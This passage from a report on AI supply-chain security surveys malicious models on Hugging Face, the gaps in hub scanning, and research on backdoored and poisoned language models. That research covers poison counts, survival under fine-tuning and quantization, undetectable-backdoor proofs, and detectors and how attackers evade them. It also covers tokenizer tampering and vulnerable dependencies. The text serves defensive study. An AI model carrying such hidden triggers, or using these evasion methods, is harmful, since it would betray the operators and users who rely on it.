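If any flag from Guardian counts, the rate is about 36,700 per million repositories, or one in 27. Under MalHug's stricter definition, it is 129 per million, or about one in 7,800, which is more than 280 times lower. Malspark's five cases amount to 22 per million GGUF repositories, or 1.5 per million of all repositories on the hub.

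False alarms explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. If 96% of Guardian's flags were also false positives, about 2,070 models would remain, or 1,470 per million, which is still eleven times MalHug's rate. But JFrog's percentage applies to a different scanner, and the remaining 4% could include demonstrations like the calculator model.

The strict counts are also small enough for one person to change them noticeably. One account, timdedid, uploaded three of Malspark's five models, and another uploaded ten of MalHug's 91. If timdedid had uploaded 30 copies instead of three, the GGUF rate would have risen from 22 to 141 per million without any increase in the number of attackers.

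Trend Micro's description of untrusted models as a systemic risk fits the number of repositories that could have carried malicious code better than the number that did. In 2024, nearly half of the repositories used a format that can carry such code, but very few contained any.

### What scans miss

These scans cover public files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes Guardian as checking the files of public repositories, and MalHug's developers left out about 55,000 models (7% of those listed) because access was restricted. No published rate applies to a company's private models, though these may well include copies of public ones.

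A scan also misses any model the hub has already deleted. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* records a malicious upload on 27 March 2026 that a researcher reported three days later and the hub then removed. The two models that Help Net Security describes stayed up for more than eight months, even though the hub's scanner had checked them. At a steady rate of 1,000 malicious uploads a year, a scan on any given day would find about eight models if each stayed up for three days, and nearly 670 if each stayed up for eight months. A low count can therefore mean that attackers are rare or that the hub removes their files quickly.

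Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies elsewhere. Faisal reports that after Hugging Face disabled all five Malspark models, a copy of one with its template unchanged was still available from Ollama, which also distributes models for personal computers.

Scanners can also miss harmful files stored alongside the weights. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, a Hong Kong report by 黃 on the Malspark scan, repeats a warning that the chat template trick could also work with models in safetensors format. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI release carried its malware in a Python script, with instructions on the page for visitors to run it. Scanning the weights would not have found the malware.

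The largest gap in these scans is that they can miss altered model behaviour. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates an attack on quantization, the rounding of weights to make a model smaller. The full-precision model seems harmless, but the version quantized to GGUF writes insecure code far more often. Neither version needs to contain malicious code that a scanner could find, so the strict rates above don't measure how many models have backdoors in their weights.

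Hub scans do not show whether anyone opened the files. The five Malspark models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 before the hub disabled them. Faisal treats the first figure as an upper limit on the number of people affected, since one person can download a model several times. The number of infections was probably much lower, because Mir2k's victims also had to run the command. Attackers can also inflate download counts. The fake OpenAI repository showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the repository, thought the figure was almost certainly artificial.

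## Experiments and theory on altered models

A model with altered weights can cause harm even when the software that runs it has no defect, so it normally has no CVE or CVSS score, and file scanners do not detect it. Nearly all the evidence about such models comes from experiments in which researchers alter a model themselves and measure how it behaves.

### Hidden triggers and how to measure them

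*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the threat to people who rely on others to train their models. Training a large network already took weeks on many graphics processors, so many users paid a cloud service to do it or started from a pre-trained model. Gu and colleagues showed that an attacker who does the training can deliver a network that performs as well as one without a backdoor on the customer's own test data but fails on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, one of their street sign classifiers classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. The idea of a Trojan inside a neural network is slightly older, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits it to Geigel in 2013.

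The customer's tests miss the problem because none of the test images has the sticker. Researchers therefore use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy about the same as in a model without the backdoor. A user who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

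Some researchers also test phrases that resemble the trigger. If the model behaves normally on those, a tester who guesses almost the right phrase will still see nothing wrong.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

The attacker in *BadNets* controls the training. An attacker without that control can still try to plant text in the training data, much of which comes from the public web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that attacks on later stages of training need access that an ordinary web user doesn't have.

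In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that a poisoner must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

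The researchers measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was about equally effective in both, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller in the largest. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest model's training text, an attacker would have had to plant about 260 million tokens.

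The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in the team's other tests. One backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning, made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar pattern for fine-tuning in both open and closed models.

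Girnus and colleagues write that poisoning as little as 0.00016% of training data can meaningfully bias a model, and they attribute this to their own research. The figure is identical to the one for Souly and colleagues' largest model. If the figure comes from there, the claim misdescribes the result, because that backdoor produced gibberish, not bias.

The experiment leaves out several difficulties a real poisoner would face. The researchers put the documents directly into the training set, so the documents did not have to get past any filters. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that makes an AI agent do something harmful in a particular situation might need more examples. The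 largest commercial models are also much bigger than 13 billion parameters. Still, the result makes it harder to dismiss poisoning because training sets are too big.

### Whether a backdoor survives changes to the model

Many people fine-tune the models they download, but Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that this did little to remove a backdoor. After one pass of fine-tuning on clean data, the average attack success rate across 17 small language models was still 99%.

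*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input and makes the model reveal its system prompt, the operator's private instructions. Fine-tuning the model to sort news articles reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so its accuracy would not have made a new owner suspicious.

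Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tests this on models that control robots, placing the backdoor in the parts of the network that fine-tuning changes least. After clean fine-tuning, average attack success was 95.3% and 91.7% in two simulated environments and 79.8% on real robots, compared with 32% to 39% for an earlier method on the same tests. Researchers will overestimate how well fine-tuning removes backdoors if they test it only on backdoors that weren't designed to survive it.

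The evidence on backdoors from pre-training is less settled. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, summarises work in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with four aims. Three of the effects lasted through later training in following instructions and preferring better answers. The fourth, making the model ignore its safety training, did not persist as strongly. Souly and colleagues consider the findings on this question inconclusive, partly because the larger models in that work had been trained on less text than is usual for their size. In their own language-switching test, continued clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but with only three cases they could not explain why.

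A user who suspects a backdoor can go beyond ordinary fine-tuning. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a defence in which the user installs a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. They ran 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model that operates software tools, with backdoors that made it delete files or transfer money, among other things. They report that installing the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of cases, but the surviving cases they list add up to 44, which is 38% of 115, so the true figure may be nearer 62%. In some of the surviving cases, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's harmless action.

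The second step, in which the researchers trained the known backdoor away, did better. After this step, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases, though the first step had probably already removed some of these. The defence was weaker when the attacker installed several backdoors together, because the first step then erased only 36% of them. The model's internal activity still showed traces of the old trigger after its behaviour returned to normal. These results are encouraging for a defender, but they come from one model, and none of the attackers had prepared for this defence.

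Fine-tuning can itself activate a backdoor, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger*. A user who tests a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it would be testing before the backdoor is active. Quantization can also activate a backdoor, as in the attack described earlier.

In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". A backdoor in the teacher may not transfer, because none of the teacher's weights are copied and a rare trigger may never come up in the prompts the developer uses. But *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes backdoors built specifically to pass from teacher to student. The backdoored teachers scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer choosing a teacher by its scores would not avoid them. The TrojAI report describes a method that passes a backdoor from a small teacher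 to a larger student.

One of Khilar's experiments comes close to how a user would merge models. She took backdoored models whose lower layers the attacker had left untouched, and added the changes from an unrelated clean fine-tune to those layers. When she changed six layers, all four backdoors survived. When she changed 13, she counted four of eight as destroyed, but average attack success was still 77%. If that average covers all eight models, the four she counted as destroyed must still have worked about half the time or more on average. Ordinary merging would also blend the layers that contain the backdoor, which might weaken it further.

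### Changing the tokenizer and leaving the weights alone

Someone can also alter a model without changing its weights, by editing its tokenizer files. A tokenizer contains a list of common letter combinations to join together, so that "New York City!" becomes four tokens. With fewer joins, the same phrase can break into 14 single characters. In *When Tokenizers Drift*, a Trend Micro study, Verma and Zhang changed how the tokenizers of five small language models did this joining, then ran the same short texts through the original and altered versions.

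The original tokenizers all used 0.321 tokens per character. The altered ones used between 0.641 and 0.731, an increase of 100% to 128%. The effect on cost follows from simple arithmetic. Verma and Zhang assume a price of $8 per million tokens and requests of 1,500 characters each, so a thousand requests contain 1.5 million characters:

cost = 1,500,000 × tokens per character × $0.000008

As the number of tokens per character rises, the space available for text shrinks in the same proportion. If a model can take in 4,000 tokens at a time, the number of characters it has room for is 4,000 divided by the average number of tokens per character.

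| Tokenizer | Tokens per character | Cost of 1,000 requests | Characters that fit in 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (all five models) | 0.321 | $3.85 | 12,460 |
| DistilGPT-2, altered | 0.641 | $7.69 | 6,240 |
| GPT-Neo 125M, altered | 0.671 | $8.05 | 5,960 |
| GPT-2, altered | 0.681 | $8.17 | 5,870 |
| Tiny GPT-2, altered | 0.704 | $8.45 | 5,680 |
| OPT-125M, altered | 0.731 | $8.77 | 5,470 |

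A chatbot with the altered tokenizer would therefore lose the start of a conversation about twice as soon. If the application cuts the oldest text first, it may drop the operator's safety instructions.

The dollar figures are only illustrative. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays for computing time, not per token, and Verma and Zhang consider the risk low for customers of commercial services, whose providers control their own tokenizers. The largest increase in token counts was 2.3 times, although Girnus and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that small changes can "double or triple" them. The identical starting figures suggest that all five models originally split text in the same way, in which case the experiment tested one tokenizer five times.

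Verma and Zhang tested three languages on GPT-2 and write that Chinese and Hindi had larger percentage increases than English. Their numbers support this only for Chinese, which rose by 114%, compared with 112% for English and 75% for Hindi. Hindi did gain more tokens per character than English, because it needed far more to start with.

They also did not measure the quality of the answers, which is a bigger gap. They describe the altered models as answering normally, but a model that learned from whole words might well do worse when it receives them letter by letter. If the answers got noticeably worse, users would complain long before anyone examined the bill.

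In a second demonstration, the researchers changed the tokenizer's normalizer, which tidies text before the tokenizer splits it. When a customer typed "yes" to a support chatbot, the system downloaded a harmless file used for testing antivirus software. This worked because the software around the chatbot ran any reply that looked like a command, which a more cautious application would not do.

Tokenizer tampering is easier to catch than altered weights. A user can compare the tokenizer files with the original publisher's, or count the tokens in a fixed text sample and look for a jump. Reconstructing the tampering afterwards is harder, and NVIDIA warns that investigators may not be able to explain the odd behaviour if the organisation logged only input and output text.

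### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

No such simple check exists for weights, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that a complete check will ever exist. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results about how well an attacker can hide a backdoor. "Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from one trained without a backdoor. Like most of modern cryptography, both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

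The first result covers a tester who can query the model but can't inspect it. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker builds a signature check into the model, which then behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. The tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. The method works for any machine learning model.

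The second result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Even a tester who has everything, including the weights and the training data, can't detect the backdoor. The proof applies to models that learn over random features, a simple design in which the early part of the network consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the later part. The attacker uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, a tester would have to find a faint pattern in what looks like noise, which is one of the problems assumed to be intractable.

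The first result offers an attacker less protection than it seems to, because someone who downloads a model has its weights and might find the signature check by inspecting the network. The second result applies even when the user has full access, but it covers random-feature models, which people don't download to run chatbots. Khilar cites later proofs that cover image-recognition networks and some other deep networks, so the theory is getting closer to the models used in practice.

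The proofs also assume an attacker who constructs the weights using cryptographic methods. Most of the attackers in the experiments above instead poison the training data, and the model learns the trigger from it. Khilar cites a 2026 argument by Kaneko that this limits how well they can hide the trigger. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from examples, the trigger can't be as hard to work out as a cryptographic signature, and someone with the weights should be able to reconstruct it.

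The theorem is about detecting backdoors, so a user might still destroy an undetectable one through further training without knowing it was there. But the theorem rules out an efficient test that could certify any model as clean regardless of who trained it.

### How well current detectors work

Detection of ordinary backdoors has improved a lot. In an earlier public competition to recover triggers from language models, the best methods found about 16% of them, no better than random guessing. According to Khilar, a Microsoft scanner published in 2026 by Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. That is a detection rate of 88%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 95%.

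The scanner works because models tend to memorise their training data, including the poisoned examples. It prompts the suspect model in many ways, looks for phrases that recur in the output, and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a significant advance but notes that it works mainly for fixed trigger phrases and might miss triggers that depend on context.

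*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, whatever their wording. The researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt. Only one had anything to do with the subject, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. They tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner but not the full scanner, which tries many more ways of drawing out text.

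Khilar's own method avoids running the suspect model at all. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned model, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. For each token in the vocabulary, it then calculates how strongly that change acts on the token. The raw result is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual value in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

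score = (effect on the token − average effect in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

The method takes each token's highest score across several layers and reports the token that ranks first. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, that token was part of the real trigger. These models had only about 360 million parameters, though the method also succeeded six more times on a model with 500 million. In a separate test of whether a model has a backdoor, the method at first flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after a correction for differences in training.

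Finding the token doesn't remove the backdoor, but deleting the token from every prompt reduced average attack success from 100% to 5% in six test models and left clean accuracy at 88%.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models with an added penalty for leaving the trace that the method detects. The method then failed on both trigger designs, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of every such model, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, but nobody has measured how many false alarms a longer list would cause.

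The method also needs a trusted base model, which is just as serious a limit for someone worried about untrusted origins. If the backdoor is already in the base model, it is present in both sets of weights and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The method can help a company check a fine-tuned version of a model it trusts, but not the original model.

Model size is another problem for methods that examine weights. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 in a model with 7 billion (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Methods that monitor a model's internal activity while it runs have done well on somewhat larger models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation of prompts with and without a trigger in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers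 knew the trigger, which a user would not.

### How common backdoored models are

These experiments can't show how many models on a hub have backdoors, because the researchers put the backdoors in the models they tested. A high attack success rate means that an attack works once someone has carried it out, but it doesn't measure how many people have tried.

At present error rates, running a detector over a whole hub would give results that are hard to use. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, which is close to the rate at which the MalHug study found malicious code. A million models would then include 100 with backdoors, and a detector that catches 88% would find 88 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, it would add about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Flags are easier to check when the detector also identifies a likely trigger,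 because someone can try the trigger and see whether the model misbehaves.

A researcher would need to test about 300 clean models without a single false alarm to be reasonably confident that the false alarm rate was no higher than 1%, and Khilar tested six. A scan that found nothing would also be hard to interpret, because it would miss backdoors designed to evade it.

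## Code and lineage studies: how risk spreads downstream

Developers build on each other's models and code, so a harmful file or a flawed library can reach people who never chose it. Researchers have found the names of flagged models in about 5,000 public code repositories, and among the language model projects whose package lists they could check, three-quarters allow a package version with a known flaw. These counts show how far the risk could spread, but they are much weaker evidence of actual danger, because a repository can mention a model that its program never loads, and a program can install a library without ever calling the flawed part.

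### Five routes to a downstream user

| Route | What passes downstream | What has to happen before it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A model file reused as it is | The publisher's own file, fetched by name | Someone runs a program that loads the file in a way that lets code inside it run |
| A derived model | The parent's weights, usually its file format, and sometimes its code | Someone loads the derived model, and the harmful part is still in it |
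| A shared library | A flaw in a package that many projects install | Someone installs a vulnerable version, the program calls the faulty function, and an attacker controls what goes into it |
| Copied code | The same mistake in a project with a different name | Someone runs that project with the faulty feature switched on, where an attacker can reach it |
| A package or container image | Whatever the builder put into it, possibly including a model | Someone runs the package, and its program loads the model or calls the flawed code |

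Whether a derived model inherits its parent's problem depends largely on what the problem is. A backdoor in the weights often survives fine-tuning. Malicious code in a pickle file endangers the developer who opens the parent model, but it normally doesn't pass on, because saving the fine-tuned model writes a new file from the numbers in memory. The new file may also be a pickle, a format that can carry code, but it normally contains none. Malicious code can still pass on in parts that the developer copies or saves along with the weights, such as the publisher's Python code, a chat template or a Keras Lambda layer.

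### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to follow flagged models downstream. They started with the 16,977 models in Protect AI's database in January 2026 and searched GitHub for files containing any of the models' exact names. They then used Hugging Face's metadata to find parent and derived models, and searched the code of Spaces, the applications that users host on Hugging Face.

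| Where they looked | Flagged models that turned up | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Models derived from flagged ones | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

More than three-quarters of the flagged models did not turn up in any GitHub code. The flagged model with the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny random image model that Hugging Face made for testing software. Developers mainly use it in automated tests, as intended.

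To study how developers use the models, the researchers kept only Python source files that were not tests. This left 1,156 files in 817 of the 5,040 repositories, or 16%. The other repositories mention a flagged model only in tests or in files that aren't Python. So 817 is a better estimate than 5,040 of how many projects might load a flagged model, although it leaves out programs in other languages.

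The package count is the least informative. Nguyen and colleagues looked for packages published by repositories that mention a flagged model, but those packages may not contain the model. Most of the 185 are container images, which could include the model's weights, a program that downloads them at startup, or neither.

In a hosted application, the owner loads the model, not the visitor, and any code in the file runs on Hugging Face's servers. An attacker might then get whatever visitors type and any access keys the owner stored there, but would not automatically get into visitors' computers. Nineteen of the recorded uses were in static pages, which have no server program that could open a pickle file.

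The counts may also be too low, because the search could not cover private code and missed any program that assembles a model's name while running. Nguyen and colleagues describe their figures as an approximation of potential exposure and do not claim that anyone has exploited it.

### A sentiment classifier and its descendants

The study's main example is a model that classifies text as positive or negative, called lxyuan/distilbert-student for short. It has more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI's database lists it as able to run code through pickle when loaded. Code in 449 repositories refers to it 594 times, the most of any flagged model apart from test models. It also appears in 82 hosted applications and has 24 fine-tuned descendants.

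The repositories include well-known projects such as Spark NLP, a language processing library from John Snow Labs, and Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. Activepieces mentions the classifier in its Hugging Face plugin and also publishes container images. According to Nguyen and colleagues, five repositories ship images containing the model.

The Activepieces case is less alarming than it sounds. The plugin file the paper cites is written in TypeScript, whereas the libraries that unpickle models are written in Python. The plugin therefore probably sends text to Hugging Face and gets back a result. In that case, the weights are never on the user's machine or in the container, and any harmful code in them would run on Hugging Face's servers. The paper calls the case a plausible pathway.

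Only four of the 24 descendants have moved to safetensors. The rest kept the older PyTorch format, which uses pickle. Most had never been scanned, and several triggered warnings about the functions their pickle files import. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the vulnerability may have spread. It could also mean only that the developers saved their models in the usual way for that format, which would not normally carry over the parent's pickle code.

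This family's 24 descendants have 11,925 downloads between them, 52% of the total for all 419 derived models. The other 395 average about 28 downloads each.

### How developers load flagged models

To find out what the 1,156 Python files do with a flagged model, the researchers replaced its name with a marker and converted each file into a graph of how data and control pass through the program. They followed the marker forward to the functions that used it, then used an algorithm to find the connections that recurred most often. This produced 809 patterns. They removed duplicates and fragments of larger patterns, then sorted the remaining 195 into four types.

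- **Direct use.** The program passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it. This was the most common type in Transformers code, with up to 121 occurrences of a single pattern.
- **Local propagation.** The program first stores the name in a variable, or downloads the file and stores its location, and loads the model a few lines later. This type appeared in 12 frameworks, more than any other.
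- **Method propagation.** The name passes through a function that the developer wrote, so someone reading the final loading step can't see which model it loads. The researchers found only eight occurrences, in two frameworks.
- **Condition-guarded use.** The program loads the model only if some condition holds, such as there being no saved copy on the machine.

None of the patterns included a check on where the model came from or whether its file had changed. The conditions in the last type decide which model to load or whether to download it. One PyTorch project downloads a checkpoint, tests a condition, and then loads the file with PyTorch's restriction on code explicitly disabled.

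This is good evidence that such checks are rare in public code, but it doesn't show that nobody makes them. The algorithm kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each framework, so it would probably miss a few developers who each verified a checksum in their own way. A company might also check models before copying them to an internal server, and its program might then look the same as one that loads unchecked models.

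Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the loading code matched the danger that the scanner had reported. A pickle warning, for example, matters only if the program opens the pickle file with a loader that can run code. They examined 289 flagged models and found 554 relevant loading steps, 553 of which met their conditions for a vulnerable use:

- 272 used functions in Transformers or Ultralytics (a library for object detection models) that the researchers classed as having no safeguard against pickle code.
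- 261 used functions that have a safeguard, but the developer left the setting out or switched it off.
- 20 used Keras or TensorFlow models that can run unsafe operations.

The middle group includes both people who accepted the risk by switching a safeguard off and people who left the setting out and so got the library's default. PyTorch's default changed in version 2.6, so the same line of code can be dangerous on one machine and much safer on another. Similarly, 16 of the 20 Keras and TensorFlow cases didn't set Keras's safe mode, which is on by default for its current file format. An up-to-date installation would therefore block some of the 553, though a library that overrides PyTorch's default would remain exposed. The 48 loading steps in Transformers code that explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to true are a stronger warning sign, because that setting lets the publisher's Python code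 run.

Even the dangerous loading steps do harm only if the flagged file is malicious, and most flags are for files that aren't. The study is therefore better evidence of developers' habits than of how many projects are compromised. If an attacker got malicious code into a popular model, few of these programs contain code that would stop it.

### What a derived model gets from its parent

Of the 419 models derived from flagged parents, 43 (about 10%) were also flagged. This is a minimum, because unscanned models can't have a flag. The 16,977 flagged models in the database were less than 1% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, so a model with a flagged parent was at least 12 times as likely to be flagged as a model picked at random.

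The derived models did not necessarily inherit the problem, because a shared tool would produce the same clustering of flags as inheritance. Four families account for 206 of the 419 derived models, and the largest, with 100, descends from Ultralytics' YOLO11 object detector. The Ultralytics loader uses pickle, so people who fine-tune YOLO11 will tend to save their models in that format whether or not anything is wrong with the parent.

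Tracing the links upwards, by contrast, suggests that few flagged models with a known parent inherited their flags from it. Nguyen and colleagues write that of the 3,765 flagged models that declare a parent, 57 (1.5%) have a parent that is also flagged. But a flagged child with a flagged parent should be counted in both directions, and the count from tracing downwards is only 43. The paper's summary table lists the 57 under parents, so it may be a count of parent models instead. Merged models, which have several parents, could then explain the difference.

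All these links come from labels that uploaders add voluntarily, and about 78% of the flagged models declare no parent. Some were presumably trained from scratch, but others may be derived models whose uploaders left the label out. The count of 419 therefore includes only declared descendants.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found family trees of very different sizes and shapes. They used methods from evolutionary biology, treating metadata and model cards as inherited traits. Members of a family resembled each other, but two models with the same parent tended to be more alike than either was to the parent, whereas in asexual reproduction a parent and child would normally be the closer pair. A user who reads only the parent model's page may therefore get an outdated idea of the child.

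*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree more formally. The root is a pre-trained model that nobody has fine-tuned. Every other model has exactly one parent, and its weights come from fine-tuning that parent on a single task:

child's weights = fine-tune(parent's weights, data for one task)

If all models followed this rule, the models affected by a bad one would be easy to find, because they would all be on the branches below it. The paper also assumes that no intermediate model is missing from the set. Both assumptions can fail on a public hub, where a merged model has several parents, a distilled one depends on its teacher and on the training text, and an uploader can delete or withhold an intermediate version. Cesarano and Monperrus add that people often refer to a quantized or converted copy by the original model's name, although it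 is a different file and can behave differently.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended that people stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could produce a full list of those models, because no software connected the dataset to what developers had made from it.

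The links between models and code are just as patchy. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) looked for the GitHub projects behind 687,653 Hugging Face models with at least one download and one like. Only 179,045 had any links in their documentation, and these led to 8,972 distinct pairs of a model project and a GitHub project.

### Shared libraries

An AI system depends on far more libraries than its developers choose. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects, covering the stages from data collection to serving a finished model. They had a language model suggest candidates for each job, then kept only those with documented use in production. The 48 projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, and following those packages' own requirements leads to 11,508.

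The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they bring in add another 309 million, or nearly four lines for each line in the projects themselves. The true total is higher, because the researchers did not trace the dependencies of C and C++ components. They also left out dependencies that exist only while a program runs, such as a container's use of the graphics driver.

These figures measure size, and a large stack doesn't necessarily contain many exploitable flaws. General infrastructure that isn't specific to AI, such as container and monitoring software, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines, and many large online services depend on similar tools. An application also doesn't have to use all 48 projects.

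Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the GitHub repositories of 52 open language models. The repositories used 482 different Python packages, and the researchers collected 890 known vulnerabilities in those packages from a database run by the security company Snyk. Three packages accounted for 71% of the vulnerabilities: the machine learning framework TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the automation tool Ansible.

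Snyk's severity ratings support the view that code execution makes scores high. Of the 29 vulnerabilities that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 24 were severe, compared with 47 of the 262 that could only crash or block a program. Overall, 34.7% of the 890 vulnerabilities were severe, well below the shares of around half found elsewhere. TensorFlow contributed many minor flaws, including 117 low-severity ones that its developers fixed in a single release.

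Of the 33 repositories that listed the package versions they needed, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. Of the 22 projects that specified a version of Transformers, 18 allowed a vulnerable one. For example, StarCoder, a model for writing code, required exactly version 4.28.1, which has known flaws.

Liu and colleagues found known flaws in 19.8% of the requirements that named one exact version and in 28.5% of those that allowed a range. They conclude that ranges increase the risk, but in practice ranges may often reduce it. The study counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version, even though Python's package installer normally picks the newest version the range allows, which may already contain the fix. When a requirement names one exact version and that version is flawed, the installer always picks it.

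The researchers also did not test whether the programs call the flawed functions. A bug in TensorFlow's image operations poses little risk to a language model project that uses TensorFlow only to read a log file. So 75.8% of the projects might need attention, but the share that an attacker could exploit is unknown.

Deliberate harm can spread the same way. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* reports that when someone published a malicious version of the Ultralytics package in 2024, developers of downstream projects such as ComfyUI, a popular image generation tool, noticed cryptocurrency mining in their own applications. Users who had only installed ComfyUI might never have heard of Ultralytics. Requiring an exact older version would have protected them in this case, while allowing a range of versions could have brought in the malicious release as easily as a fix.

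### Copied code in inference servers

A package manager can list a project's libraries, but it can't detect code that a developer has copied from elsewhere. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025), by a researcher at the security company Oligo, describes one dangerous coding practice found in at least six inference servers, the programs that run a model and answer requests.

Large models run on several processors or machines, so the parts of a server have to exchange messages. These servers used a library called ZeroMQ, whose Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it. If the connection is open to a network and doesn't check who is sending, anyone who can reach it can send a pickle that runs code. The attack doesn't require a downloaded model, so even a company that uses only models it trained itself is exposed.

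Lumelsky first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then searched other servers for it.

| Server | Outcome by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Fixed in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, a text format that can't run code |
| vLLM | Fixed in May 2025 by making a newer engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Fixed in May 2025 by checking that messages come from an approved sender |
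| Modular Max Server | Fixed in June 2025 by replacing pickle with a data-only format |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Still vulnerable |

The evidence of copying is strong for some of these projects and thin for others. The flawed file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's server borrowed from both. Lumelsky offers no comparable evidence for TensorRT-LLM. Its developers might have chosen the same convenient function independently, particularly since the documentation rarely warns about it. The fix would be the same either way, but searching for copied files would find only some of the cases.

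Lumelsky also reports thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. He found them by searching for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens, which other kinds of software send too. He says some clearly belong to inference servers in production but doesn't say how many. Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack.

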